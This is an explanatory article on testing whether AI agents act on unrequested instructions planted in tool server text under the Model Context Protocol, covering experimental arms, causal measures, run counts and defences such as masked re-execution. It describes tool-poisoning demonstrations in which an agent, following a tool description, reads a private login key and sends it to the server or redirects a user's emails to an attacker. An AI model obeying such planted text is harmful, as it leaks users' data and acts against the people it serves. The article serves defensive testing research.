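# Testing whether AI agents follow unrequested instructions from external tools

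## How tool servers address agents, and which instructions count as unrequested

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions such as a weather lookup, a file search or an email sender. The model calls a tool by name, and an ordinary program runs it. Many tools come from outside suppliers, who publish them through tool servers. These are programs, on the user's machine or elsewhere on the network, that offer tools to any agent that connects. A server also supplies text describing what each tool does and what it returned when it ran. The model reads this text alongside the user's request, and whoever runs the server can put a request of their own into it. For example, an agent asked for a weather forecast may also do something the user didn't request, because the weather server's text contained an instruction to do it.

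Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for placing instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent acts on them. Measuring how often this works is complicated because agents call tools for many reasons, and some text that looks like a planted instruction is ordinary advice on using the tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for communication between agents and tool servers. Microsoft's survey of MCP servers, *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, drew on one public registry that listed more than 7,000. The current revision of the standard dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP project plans the next for 30 March 2027.

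### The agent loop

Between the model and the server stands the client, the program that connects to servers, builds the model's prompt and carries out its calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a client, and so is Cursor, a code editor with an agent inside it. The running example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification that defines tools, is a weather lookup. When a user asks such an agent about the weather in New York, this happens:

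1. The client requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns the name of the weather tool, a description of it, and a description of each parameter it takes.
2. The client assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the developer's standing orders), the tool list, the conversation so far and the user's question, and sends it to the model.
3. The model either answers in text or asks for a tool call. Here it names the weather tool and supplies "New York".
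4. The client sends the call to the server, sometimes after asking the user for approval. The server returns a result: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The client adds the result to what the model has already read and runs the model again. The model can ask for another call or give its answer, and the loop ends when it produces a response with no tool call in it.

Anthropic documents the same cycle for its agent software, where a quick question might take two or three passes and a complex task can chain dozens of calls. GitHub describes the client's part in its Copilot agent as "purely mechanical": the client executes what the model asked for and calls the model again, and the model decides when to stop.

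So nothing in the loop itself checks whether a call serves the user's request. The specification recommends that a person be able to deny any call, but Anthropic's software, for one, lets developers list tools that run without approval. Where nobody approves calls, the model's choice at step 3 alone determines whether a call runs, so a test of unrequested instructions has to observe that choice.

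Anthropic notes that the system prompt, tool definitions, tool inputs and tool outputs all accumulate in the model's context over a session, without resetting between passes. A sentence the weather server supplied at step 1 can therefore affect a call the model makes much later for a different purpose. When the context runs short of space, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary.

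### Where a server's words enter

A channel is a place where text from the server enters the agent's context. The most obvious channel is the tool description. The one in the specification's example is only seven words long, but the field is free text, so a developer can write much more. Each parameter also has a description. The example describes the location parameter as "City name or zip code", and a developer whose database holds only English place names might add that the city should be in English. The model can read all these descriptions before any tool has run, and it reads them even if it never calls the tool.

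Some clients don't show the model every tool description. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default loads only tool names and server instructions when a session starts, and fetches a tool's description when the model searches for it. It also truncates server instructions and descriptions loaded at the start to 4,096 characters, and descriptions found by searching to 16,384. If a test puts the request for an extra action past the cutoff, or in a description the model never looked up, the agent's failure to act on it is not evidence of resistance.

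Tool results enter the model's context later, after it calls a tool. A result can contain text, images, audio, structured data or links to further material, and some of its text may not have been written by the server's developer. A weather server generates its own forecast, but a server that fetches web pages or emails passes on whatever those contain. Anthropic warns users that such servers can expose them to prompt injection.

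The specification distinguishes errors from ordinary results and divides them into protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, and tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Clients *may* pass protocol errors to the model and *should* pass on tool execution errors, so that it can correct itself and retry. An error message can therefore legitimately tell the model what to do next ("city not found; give the name in English"), which makes it hard to tell guidance from anything else in the message. In practice, servers often return errors as ordinary results. Microsoft collected 5,983 tool results that carried no error flag, and its judge, GPT-4.1, decided that 3,536 of them reported errors. A tester who plants text only in flagged errors will miss the form in which many servers report them.

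MCP also has a field called "instructions", which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) defines as optional guidance for the model on how to use the server effectively. This text may not reach the model. Under the July 2026 revision, the server returns it only in answer to a discovery request, which clients can skip. In earlier revisions it came with the opening handshake, according to modelcontextprotocol.info's *Server Instructions in Practice*, an unofficial guide. Clients that do receive the text choose what to do with it, and their choices differ. Model Context Protocol's *Class DiscoverResult*, a reference page for the official C# library, gives inclusion in a system prompt as an example, not a requirement. Text in the system prompt sits among the developer's own standing instructions, which model makers generally train their models to rank above a user's.

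The server's developer usually cannot see any of this. According to Microsoft's survey, servers have no information about which client or model is using them and present the same tools and text to all of them.

### Guidance and unrequested instructions

An unrequested instruction is text from a tool server that tells the agent to do something the user did not ask for and the task does not need. Such text can't be identified by grammar alone, because legitimate guidance also uses many imperatives. In its post on server instructions, the Model Context Protocol project recommends lines such as one telling the model to authenticate before fetching anything, which users don't ask for but the task needs. Some examples in the post direct the model to another server's tools, such as using the file server to save a local copy of a database export. The post advises against instructions that tell the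 model to talk like a pirate and suggest that users switch to Linux, because these have nothing to do with the server or its tools. That criterion is close to the definition used here.

The word "needs" makes the definition relative to a task. If the weather server's text also asks the agent to call a feedback tool, that instruction is unrequested when the user wants a forecast, but it is guidance when the user wants to complain about yesterday's forecast. A tester therefore has to specify the user's request before classifying the server's text.

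An instruction also counts as unrequested if it is falsely presented as necessary for the user's task. A server's message may state that its tool will fail unless the agent first does something else, and the agent often cannot check this. The tester wrote the server, so they know whether the requirement is real. An agent that follows a false requirement has still done something the task did not need, though its mistake may be about the facts rather than about whose instructions to follow.

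Some real server instructions are borderline. The search server for the Claude Code documentation comes with instructions from Anthropic that are mostly usage notes, but they include the instruction to "prefer information returned by this server over prior knowledge". This is sensible advice for questions about a fast-changing product, but it also concerns how far the model should trust the server itself. It asks for no separate action, so it falls outside the definition, but a study that counted every imperative would have to decide how to classify it.

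The source of an instruction matters even when the request is reasonable, because model makers assign authority by source. In its March 2026 account of how its models should behave, OpenAI lists itself, developers and users as sources of instructions, and ranks them to settle conflicts. A weather server is none of these. But models read everything as one run of text. In a post on the labels that servers attach to their tools, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

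### From web pages to tool descriptions

The idea that the attacker need not be the user goes back to February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described *indirect* prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material from another source. One demonstration used a search application built on GPT-4. Greshake and colleagues placed one instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and a second behind a particular search query, so the harmless-looking page only had to get the model to run that query.

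Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) gave the name "tool poisoning" to instructions hidden in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user typically does not, and classed it as a form of indirect prompt injection. The company ran two experiments with Cursor. In the first, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions to read private files, including a login key, and send their contents to the server in a spare parameter. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full input. In the second, which did not require anyone to call the malicious tool, the adding tool's description contained instructions about an email tool from a trusted server. The agent then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named another recipient.

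Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two authors, explained why in a separate account. Clients put tool descriptions directly into the agent's prompt, and most combine the descriptions from all servers into one text. Beurer-Kellner added that tool responses can also carry such instructions, and that a server can change a description after the user has come to trust it.

These demonstrations show that an agent can follow planted instructions, but they include no rates or comparison runs. They hardly needed either, because an agent has no reason to read out a login key in order to add two numbers, so when it does, the planted text is the only plausible cause. Other causes become plausible when the planted text requests something an agent might do anyway.

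### Why test with harmless requests

It would be simpler to stay with stolen keys, then. But a harmful request tests two dispositions at once. Put three requests in the weather server's text, for a user who only wants the forecast:

| Request in the server's text | Does the forecast need it? | Harmful? | What it may mean if the agent does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the city in English | Yes | No | The agent uses the tool badly, or never saw the text |
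| Also call the feedback tool | No | No | The agent gives the server's request no weight, or never saw the text |
| Send the user's files | No | Yes | Either of the above, or the agent avoids the harm whoever asks |

An agent that refuses to send the files may have recognised that a weather server has no authority to give it orders. Or it may object to sending private files to strangers, and would also refuse the same request from the user. The refusal looks the same in both cases. An agent that refuses for the second reason is safe against this request but may follow any request that does not look dangerous, including one whose harm depends on facts the agent cannot see.

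The feedback request removes most of that ambiguity. An agent has little reason to object to it except its source, so whether the agent acts on it is evidence of how it treats that source. Testers can also run harmless requests many times without damage, and similarly mild requests appear in real public servers. But the rate at which agents follow harmless requests cannot predict the rate for harmful ones, because caution about harm also affects how agents respond to those. Another difficulty is that a helpful agent with access to a feedback tool might call it unprompted.

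### Two questions for any test

A test therefore has to answer two separate questions: did the action happen, and did the instruction cause it?

The client's log of tool calls or the server's log of what it received can show whether the agent took the instructed action. The agent's own account is not enough, since in the email experiment the agent mentioned the changed recipient only in the arguments of the call itself. If the action did not happen, the tester also needs evidence that the text was in the model's context, and modelcontextprotocol.info recommends keeping the client's request log for that purpose.

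Testing whether an instruction changed an agent's behavior requires comparing sessions with and without it. The Model Context Protocol project's post on server instructions reports a small comparison of this kind. The server's instructions told models to review code changes in three steps: open a draft review, attach comments to particular lines, then submit. The test covered 40 sessions, half with this text and half without. The text was guidance rather than an unrequested instruction, but the same method works for both. GPT-5-Mini followed the three steps in 8 of 10 sessions with the text and 2 of 10 without it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 9 of 10 sessions with the text and all 10 without it. If the test had included only sessions with the text, Claude Sonnet 4 would have appeared more obedient than GPT-5-Mini.

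## How to tell compliance from incidental tool use

Suppose the weather server's text includes an instruction to call its feedback tool after every forecast. A tester gives an agent 100 forecast requests and finds 47 feedback calls in the log. Only the calls the agent made because of the instruction count as compliance. Any it would have made without the instruction are incidental tool use, and if there were some, 47 overstates the instruction's effect. The log does not show which calls were which.

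To estimate how many feedback calls are compliance and how many are incidental, the tester can give the agent the same requests with a neutral control, in which the server's text is identical except that the instruction is removed. Suppose the agent makes 18 feedback calls in the control. Comparing that rate with the rate when the instruction is present gives an estimate of how many calls the instruction caused.

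### Three measures from two rates

Let p1 be the rate of the action with the instruction (47%) and p0 the rate under the neutral control (18%). Now sort the runs by what the agent would do under each text. It might call the feedback tool under both, under neither, only with the instruction, or only without it, because the demand put the agent off. The tester never learns which kind a particular run is, since each run has only one text. But p1 adds the runs that call under both texts to those that call only with the instruction, and p0 adds the runs that call under both to those that call only without it. Subtraction removes the runs that call under both:

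p1 − p0 = (share of runs the instruction converts) − (share of runs it puts off)

If the instruction never stops the agent from making a call it would otherwise have made, we can calculate the rest from the two rates. Of 100 runs, 18 would contain the call anyway, 29 contain it because of the instruction, and 53 would not contain it with either text.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | Range if the instruction can also put the agent off |
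|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable compliance: the share of all runs that the instruction converts | p1 − p0 | 29 points | 29 to 47 points |
| The share of observed actions due to the instruction | (p1 − p0) / p1 | 29 of 47, or 62% | 62% to 100% |
| The share of otherwise inactive runs that the instruction converts | (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) | 29 of 82, or 35% | 35% to 57% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived all three formulas as probabilities that one event caused another. With random assignment, the last formula equals what economists call the persuasion rate. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, trace it to a 2007 study of biased news media and voters.

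The right measure depends on the question. The 29-point difference shows how much extra activity a server causes. The 62% is relevant when someone finds a feedback call in a log and wonders whether the server's text was responsible. The 35% persuasion rate is useful for comparing agents with different habits. If a second agent leaves feedback in 70% of neutral runs and 85% of instructed ones, its attributable compliance is only 15 points, but the instruction produced feedback in half of the runs that would otherwise have had none. Jun and Lee make the same point about voters: the plain difference is small when few people are left to persuade, however well the message works on them. The persuasion rate becomes less reliable as p0 approaches 100%, because it rests on fewer and fewer runs. In the previous section's comparison of review instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the three steps in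 all 10 sessions without the text, so the persuasion rate is undefined because its denominator is zero.

All three measures require that the two sets of runs differ only in the server's text. Tian and Pearl call this condition exogeneity, and random assignment secures it if every run starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. The tester should also interleave runs with the two texts, because the provider may change the model between sets run at different times.

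The other assumption, that the instruction never discourages the agent from calling the tool, is harder to defend. Tian and Pearl call it monotonicity, and Jun and Lee call it "no backlash". An agent trained to resist planted instructions may avoid the tool that a server pushes. In the extreme case, the instruction would have prevented the feedback call in all 18 neutral runs that contain one. It must then have caused the call in all 47 runs that contain one when the instruction is present, which gives the upper ends of the ranges in the table. The formulas are therefore lower limits when backlash is possible. Even without the assumption, the difference p1 − p0 is the net change in the call rate.

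Backlash can hide compliance entirely. An example in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) has two groups of equal size. A treatment raises the rate of some outcome from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. The overall rate falls from 45% to 25%, which looks like the opposite of compliance, yet at least 60% of the outcomes that occurred under the treatment were due to it. Models do sometimes move in opposite directions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) varied three components of a prompt and recorded how often seven models called tools. Adding one of them, the requested operation, raised Mistral-7B's call rate by 13.6 points from a base of 7.5% and lowered the rate of the other six models. A tester should therefore compute the measures for each model and type of task before pooling them.

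The agent must also have read the text. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested an identical payload in many places and counted successes only among the runs where the agent had read it. A tester who does this has to apply the same filter to the neutral runs. Alternatively, the tester can take the difference between the two sets over all runs and divide it by the share of runs that loaded the text. If that share is 80% in both sets, a difference of 29 points over all runs means about 36 points among the runs where the agent read the text.

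### The arms of a full design

A test needs at least two arms, one with the instruction and one neutral control, but a full design has five. With only two, a tester cannot explain why the agent often takes the action in the control arm (a high p0), or tell whether a low rate in the instruction arm (a low p1) means the agent resisted the instruction or was unable to follow it.

| Arm | What the agent has | What the arm helps to rule out |
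|---|---|---|
| Server absent | The user's request and the agent's other tools | The agent does the same thing by other means, or the scoring picks up something else |
| Bare description | The tool, with its name and one plain line about its function | The mere presence of the tool explains the calls |
| Neutral text | Text of the same length and layout that asks for nothing | Extra text, or a mention of the tool, explains the calls |
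| Instruction | The same text with the request in it | (This is the rate to explain) |
| Same words from the user | The request in the user's message, with neutral text from the server | The agent cannot do the act, or objects to it whoever asks |

An agent cannot call the server's feedback tool when the server is absent, so any score above zero in that arm points to a fault in the scoring. The arm matters more when the requested action is common, like a web search or saving a file, because the agent may do it with another server's tool. Microsoft's survey found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". The log therefore has to record which server received each call as well as the tool's name.

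Testing with the bare description shows how often the agent uses the tool just because it is available. This neutral rate differs a lot between models. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) covers five models from three vendors, and their ordinary behaviour ranges from calling tools too rarely to calling them too often. A neutral rate measured on one model therefore can't be used for another.

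Neutral text takes the most care to write. If the instruction mentions the feedback tool and the neutral text discusses cloud cover, the difference between the arms combines the effect of being asked with the effect of being reminded that the tool exists. A better control mentions the tool in the same place and with similar words, for example by stating that it stores comments about forecasts. A line saying that no action is needed is not quite neutral either, because it may hold calls down. (Even with such a line, two models in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) called a deletion tool in more than half of the runs.)

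A neutral version of the server text can match the original in more than word count. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a simulated user relied on certain information in its prompt by shuffling the contents among the slots while leaving every label and slot in place. The prompt kept the same total length and look but was now mostly false. After the shuffle, 10.6% of the items still had their true description, so the control retained some of the information it was meant to remove. Neutral server text can similarly retain requests, so someone other than its writer should check it for them.

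The effect of length alone seems to depend on the setting. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) padded a Chinese version of an agent benchmark back to the length of the English prompt, and the results moved by less than half a percentage point. It did not pad each document separately, so it could not fully rule out a length effect in any one of them. Matching the length of the particular text under test avoids this problem.

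In the last arm, the user makes the request instead of the server. If the agent calls the feedback tool in 95% of runs when the user asks and 47% when the server asks, the source of the request makes a large difference. If the agent calls it in only 50% of runs when the user asks, then 47% is close to the highest rate the agent can or will reach, and the server has nearly as much influence as the user. Without this arm, we couldn't distinguish an agent that tries to call the tool and fails from one that ignores the server.

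### Why a description alone changes tool choice

The bare and neutral arms are needed because the wording of a tool's description affects models even when it doesn't describe what the tool does. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 test cases from a public function-calling benchmark, each with a user's query and the one tool needed to answer it. They added a second tool to each case, with the same interface but an edited description, and counted how often a model used each tool correctly.

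The order in which the tools were listed affected which one the models used. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and 0.0%. To control for this, Faghih and colleagues ran every case in both orders, which made 516 cases per comparison. The table compares usage of the edited tool with usage of the original.

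| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer wording | 49.4% to 37.4% | 38.2% to 38.0% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 55.2% to 42.2% | 39.0% to 36.8% |
| Says the tool is actively maintained | 79.7% to 18.6% | 47.7% to 27.1% |
| Says it is the most effective for the purpose | 79.5% to 18.0% | 58.1% to 18.2% |
| Says it should be called whenever possible | 71.5% to 23.6% | 49.8% to 25.4% |
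| Says both of the last two things | 78.3% to 10.5% | 66.9% to 8.5% |
| Several edits combined | 75.6% to 6.2% | 69.6% to 6.2% |

The first four edits contain no instruction, yet the claim of effectiveness increased both models' use of the tool more than the sentence telling them to call it. If a tester's "neutral" text praises the tool, or just says that someone maintains it, the baseline p0 could be so high that the instruction appears to have little effect. Longer wording also increased GPT-4.1's use of the tool, though the rewriting may have added detail as well as words. In a comparison of ten models, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to the sentence that combined a claim of effectiveness with an instruction to use the tool. It used the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none.

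Faghih and colleagues argue that a model choosing between tools can rely only on their descriptions, and nothing ties a description to what the tool really does. That explanation is plausible for their setup, but the setup limits what we can infer from the results about unrequested actions. Each query needed a tool and either tool would do, so a model that preferred the better-advertised one still did what the user wanted. The experiment didn't test whether praise would also get a model to call a feedback tool that the task doesn't need, so the numbers cannot simply be applied to that case.

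Other work on tool preferences offers ways to find out which part of a description leads an agent to choose a tool. In *BiasBusters* (2025), the experimenters scrambled descriptions and parameter texts separately, then swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools to see whether the preference moved with the description. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) uses balanced tool positions and a conditional logit, a statistical model of choice among options, to estimate the effects of wording and position together. A tester with several tools on one server can use the same methods to keep position from skewing the comparison.

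### A decoy tool and a unique argument

An instruction might raise the number of feedback calls simply by making the agent more likely to call tools in general. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates* reports that changing a model's internal activations along a single direction moved its call rate from near zero to near one without changing which tool it selected. Server text that discusses tools at length might conceivably have a similar effect.

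A decoy tool can show whether the instruction makes the agent more ready to call tools in general. The decoy sits on the same server, but the task doesn't need it and the instruction doesn't name it. It might save a forecast to a list, for example. It should be as easy to call as the feedback tool, with a description of similar length and tone. Suppose calls to the decoy rise from 15% in the neutral arm to 20% in the instruction arm. Then about 5 points of the 29-point rise in feedback calls may reflect general readiness, leaving 24 that are specific to the feedback tool. This subtraction assumes that general readiness raises both rates equally. It also overestimates the specific effect if the tools compete, because an agent that has just left feedback may stop there and skip the decoy. Swapping the tools' roles in half the runs removes any difference in their natural appeal, but not the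 competition.

The tester can instead request an argument the agent could not produce by chance, such as a code of eight random letters and digits generated anew for each run. There are about 2.8 trillion such codes, so if the right one appears in a call, it came from the server's text. The code is a form of canary, a unique string planted so that its later appearance shows what the agent did. If the neutral text contains no code, the neutral rate of feedback calls with the right code is practically zero, so the tester can use the raw rate without correcting for it.

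However, the code does not show why the agent made the call. An agent that was going to leave feedback anyway may see the code in the text and fill it in. In the example, all 47 calls could contain the code even if the instruction caused only 29 of them. The tester therefore still needs the neutral comparison, counting calls with any argument. A neutral text that displays a code without asking for it is also useful, because it shows how often agents copy the code anyway. Counting only calls with the code can also miss compliance, because an agent may follow the request but leave out the code.

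Text from a tool can influence an agent's action without the agent disobeying its user. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases around actions like a bank transfer to Alice. In one version, the user supplied a value the action required, such as Alice's account number, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplied it. The action and its authorization were identical. They then computed a score that some defences use to detect injections, based on how far the action depends on outside text rather than the user's words. Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both scoring models. On average, this changed the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorized one did.

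The tool's text properly influenced those transfers, since an agent asked to pay Alice has to get her account number from somewhere. A causal test can show that the tool's text produced an action, but telling whether the action was unrequested requires comparing it with the user's request.

### Crossing an instruction with social pressure

Testers often want to know whether an instruction works better with social pressure, meaning an appeal to authority, urgency, obligation or what others have done. The obvious comparison is a plain instruction against a pressured one. But pressure may increase tool calls by itself, just as claims of effectiveness did for Faghih and colleagues. The remedy is to cross the two factors, so that each appears with and without the other. With invented rates again:

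| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 18% | 25% |
| Instruction | 47% | 68% |

The instruction adds 47 − 18 = 29 points without pressure and 68 − 25 = 43 points with it. The interaction, 43 − 29 = 14 points, is how much more the instruction adds under pressure. A tester who had only the bottom row would have attributed 68 − 47 = 21 points of extra compliance to pressure, although 7 of those points (25 − 18) appear even without the instruction.

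The pressure-only cell is hard to write because urgency is normally about something. One option is to attach the pressure to a statement of fact, such as "thousands of agents left feedback this week", but an agent may still infer a request from it. Some of the 7 points could then be compliance with an implied instruction, and the 14 points would be too low.

The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. Faghih and colleagues did not set out to run such a design, but three of their edits supply most of one: a claim that the tool is the most effective, a statement that it should be called whenever possible, and both together. The missing condition has neither edit, so the two tools are identical and share usage equally once order is averaged out, at 46.9% each for GPT-4.1 and about 38% each for Qwen2.5-7B. For GPT-4.1, the statement added about 25 percentage points on its own and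 nothing on top of the claim, because usage was already near its ceiling. For Qwen2.5-7B, it added about 11 points alone and 9 on top of the claim, a slightly negative interaction. But measured as the ratio of the edited tool's usage to the original's, the statement multiplied Qwen's preference by 1.96 alone and by about 2.5 on top of the claim, a positive interaction.

The tester should choose the scale and predict the direction before seeing results. Ahad and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with 14 tasks and a defence that they switched on and off. They predicted that the defence would make users lose more of their authorized outcomes when outside text conflicted with the request than when it agreed. The interaction was 24 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 47, and they reported that the test did not support their prediction.

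### The instruction-data separation score

The idea of comparing the same words from two sources has a formal version. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, describe a model as a function g with two inputs, instructions and data. Take a task s, some data d, and an unrelated request x, which they call a probe. The separation score is the average dissimilarity between two distributions of output:

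separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here D is any measure of how different two distributions are. The probe is in the data on the left, where the model should only process it, and among the instructions on the right, where the model should carry it out. A model that just joined its two inputs would behave the same in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this score directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues instead look for a "surprise witness", a word that almost always appears when a model carries out the probe and almost never otherwise. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe at the end asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered the probe. Among cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions,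 the practical score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. A second score, "utility", is the rate at which the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions. The witness serves the same purpose as the unique argument, and the utility score corresponds to the arm where the user makes the request.

On 9,160 cases, nine models from 2024 or earlier had separation scores between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 20.8% with a plain prompt and 95.3% with the best prompt that Zverev and colleagues found for it, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test data. Gemma-2B's high score calls for caution because the model carried out only 36.7% of probes even when they were instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate well because they struggle to do two tasks at once.

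The score's main weakness for tool calls is that it has no neutral arm. It assumes the witness is nearly impossible without the probe, which is true of a word like "murder" in a sentiment analysis but not of a feedback call. Consider an agent that always obeys its user, ignores every instruction from servers and leaves feedback in 18% of runs out of habit. It should score 100%, but it would score 82% if the call itself were the witness. The experiments also covered only single exchanges without tools, and they put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for the real distinction, because models learn to respond to users' commands too. With tool servers the roles can be reversed, because some clients put server text in the system prompt.

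### Rerunning a step without the user's task

The methods so far compare rates over many runs. A defence that guards a live agent has to judge a single call, and several such defences do so by rerunning the step with something changed. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's task. They reason that an agent under the control of planted text no longer depends on what its user wanted, so its next call should persist when the user's request disappears. The procedure, masked re-execution, goes like this:

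1. The agent proposes its next tool calls in the normal way.
2. The defence gives the same model the tool outputs collected so far, but replaces the user's task with a general prompt that tells it to summarize the content and execute any instructions in it.
3. It stores whatever calls the model makes in this masked run. The store is necessary because the masked run has no user task to finish and often gets to the planted one earlier.
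4. It compares the agent's proposed calls with the stored ones, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and stops the agent if any pair is too similar.

Zhu and colleagues tested this method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces and services with 629 attack cases. It cut the success rate of the most effective attack on GPT-4o from 51.03% to 0.95%. It also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 80.41% to 68.04%. The method raised false alarms in 9.28% of harmless tasks. In all nine cases, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page, so the call persisted without the user's task for a legitimate reason. Zhu and colleagues count these cases as real risks, but under the definition of an unrequested instruction used here they would be errors, because the user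 did ask.

Of 66 examined attacks that got through, across three models, 73% worked through the agent's written answer, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the agent reused results it already had while the masked run fetched them again, so the calls did not match. In the rest, the agent made up information or called functions that did not exist.

Masked re-execution can mistake incidental calls for compliance, which these figures don't show. The masked prompt tells the model to execute instructions, so the masked run will tend to call the feedback tool whenever the server's text requests it. Any feedback call in the original run then matches, even if the agent would have made it anyway. For the weather server, the method would attribute all 47 calls to the text, although 18 were incidental. The method tests whether a call depends on the user's task, and an incidental feedback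 call may depend on neither the task nor the instruction.

The reverse test, which keeps the user's task and weakens the tool text, is closer to what a tester needs. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites commands in the tool text as descriptions, so that an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text says to send one. It then checks whether the agent still proposes the call. The earlier steps of the original run are copied into the rerun, because otherwise small differences in planning accumulate and the runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the text. *CausalArmor* (2026) takes a related approach, deleting one span of text at a time and measuring the change in the model's output probabilities.

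He et al. define the "control effect" of the text on a call as log p − log p0, where p is the probability of the call with the original text and p0 is its probability when the text still informs the agent but no longer steers it. This is closely related to the measures above. With p = 47% and p0 = 18%, the control effect is 0.96 in natural logarithms, and 1 − e^(−0.96) gives the same 62% of calls due to the instruction.

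Commercial models usually don't reveal such probabilities, so the defence in *AttriGuard* relies on a single rerun, whose result can be affected by chance. Suppose every weather run is alike and the agent leaves feedback in a random 18% of neutral reruns. A call from the original run won't reappear 82% of the time, so the test will attribute 82% of calls to the text, whereas the formula gives 62%. The two figures agree only if the circumstances of each run, rather than chance, determine whether the agent calls the tool. Ahad and colleagues also found that the defence did not clearly separate matched actions. It blocked 47.1% of authorized ones and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference compatible with chance. A tester, who isn't guarding a live agent, can rerun the same step many times under neutral text to estimate p0 for that step directly.

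## How many runs are needed, and what a zero shows

The examples so far treat 47% and 18% as exact rates, but a tester can only estimate rates from a limited number of runs. The problem is clearest when no run shows compliance. Suppose an agent gets ten forecast requests with the feedback instruction in the server's text and never calls the feedback tool. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate p estimated from n runs is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0 this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten runs prove the agent never complies.

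Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 data points, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval. For a count of zero, the Wilson interval's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96.

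| Runs, none with the action | Upper limit, 95% Wilson interval | Upper limit, one-sided 95% exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

An agent that follows the instruction more than a quarter of the time can still show zero cases in ten runs. The last column gives the rate at which an agent would have a 5% chance of never following the instruction in that many runs. When the number of runs, n, is larger, this rate is close to 3/n.

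Either limit applies only to runs like the ones in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, and pointed out that this does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attempt would fail. The Wilson limit for 6,000 failures, 0.06%, covers only further attempts of the same kind. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the strongest existing attack succeeded against a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent 11% of the time, and new attacks written for that model reached 81%.

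### Comparing two arms

Compliance is a difference between two rates, which is less certain than either rate alone. If 47 of 100 instructed runs and 18 of 100 neutral runs contain a feedback call, the 95% interval for the 29-point difference runs from 16 to 41 points. (This uses Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals.)

The tester can work out the number of runs in advance from the smallest difference worth detecting. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

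n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

| Difference to detect | Independent runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 47% against 18% | 38 |
| 10% against 5% | 432 |
| 5% against 1% | 282 |
| The 14-point interaction between instruction and pressure | 322 in each of four arms |

The last row uses the invented rates from the crossed design (18%, 25%, 47% and 68%) and adds the variances of all four arms. A tester who sized the experiment for the plain effect of the instruction would have little chance of detecting the interaction. The formula somewhat underestimates the runs needed at low rates, because 282 runs at 1% contain only about three actions. A standard correction for small counts raises the 282 to about 330.

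A test with too few runs will often find no significant difference, which isn't evidence that the two arms are alike. If neither arm makes any feedback calls in 150 runs, the confidence interval for the difference still extends 2.5 percentage points either way. To argue that an instruction has practically no effect, the tester has to choose a margin beforehand and show that the whole interval lies inside it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this when comparing three clients for coding agents, with margins of 2, 3 and 5 points. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, they would have missed a difference of about 12 points about half the time.

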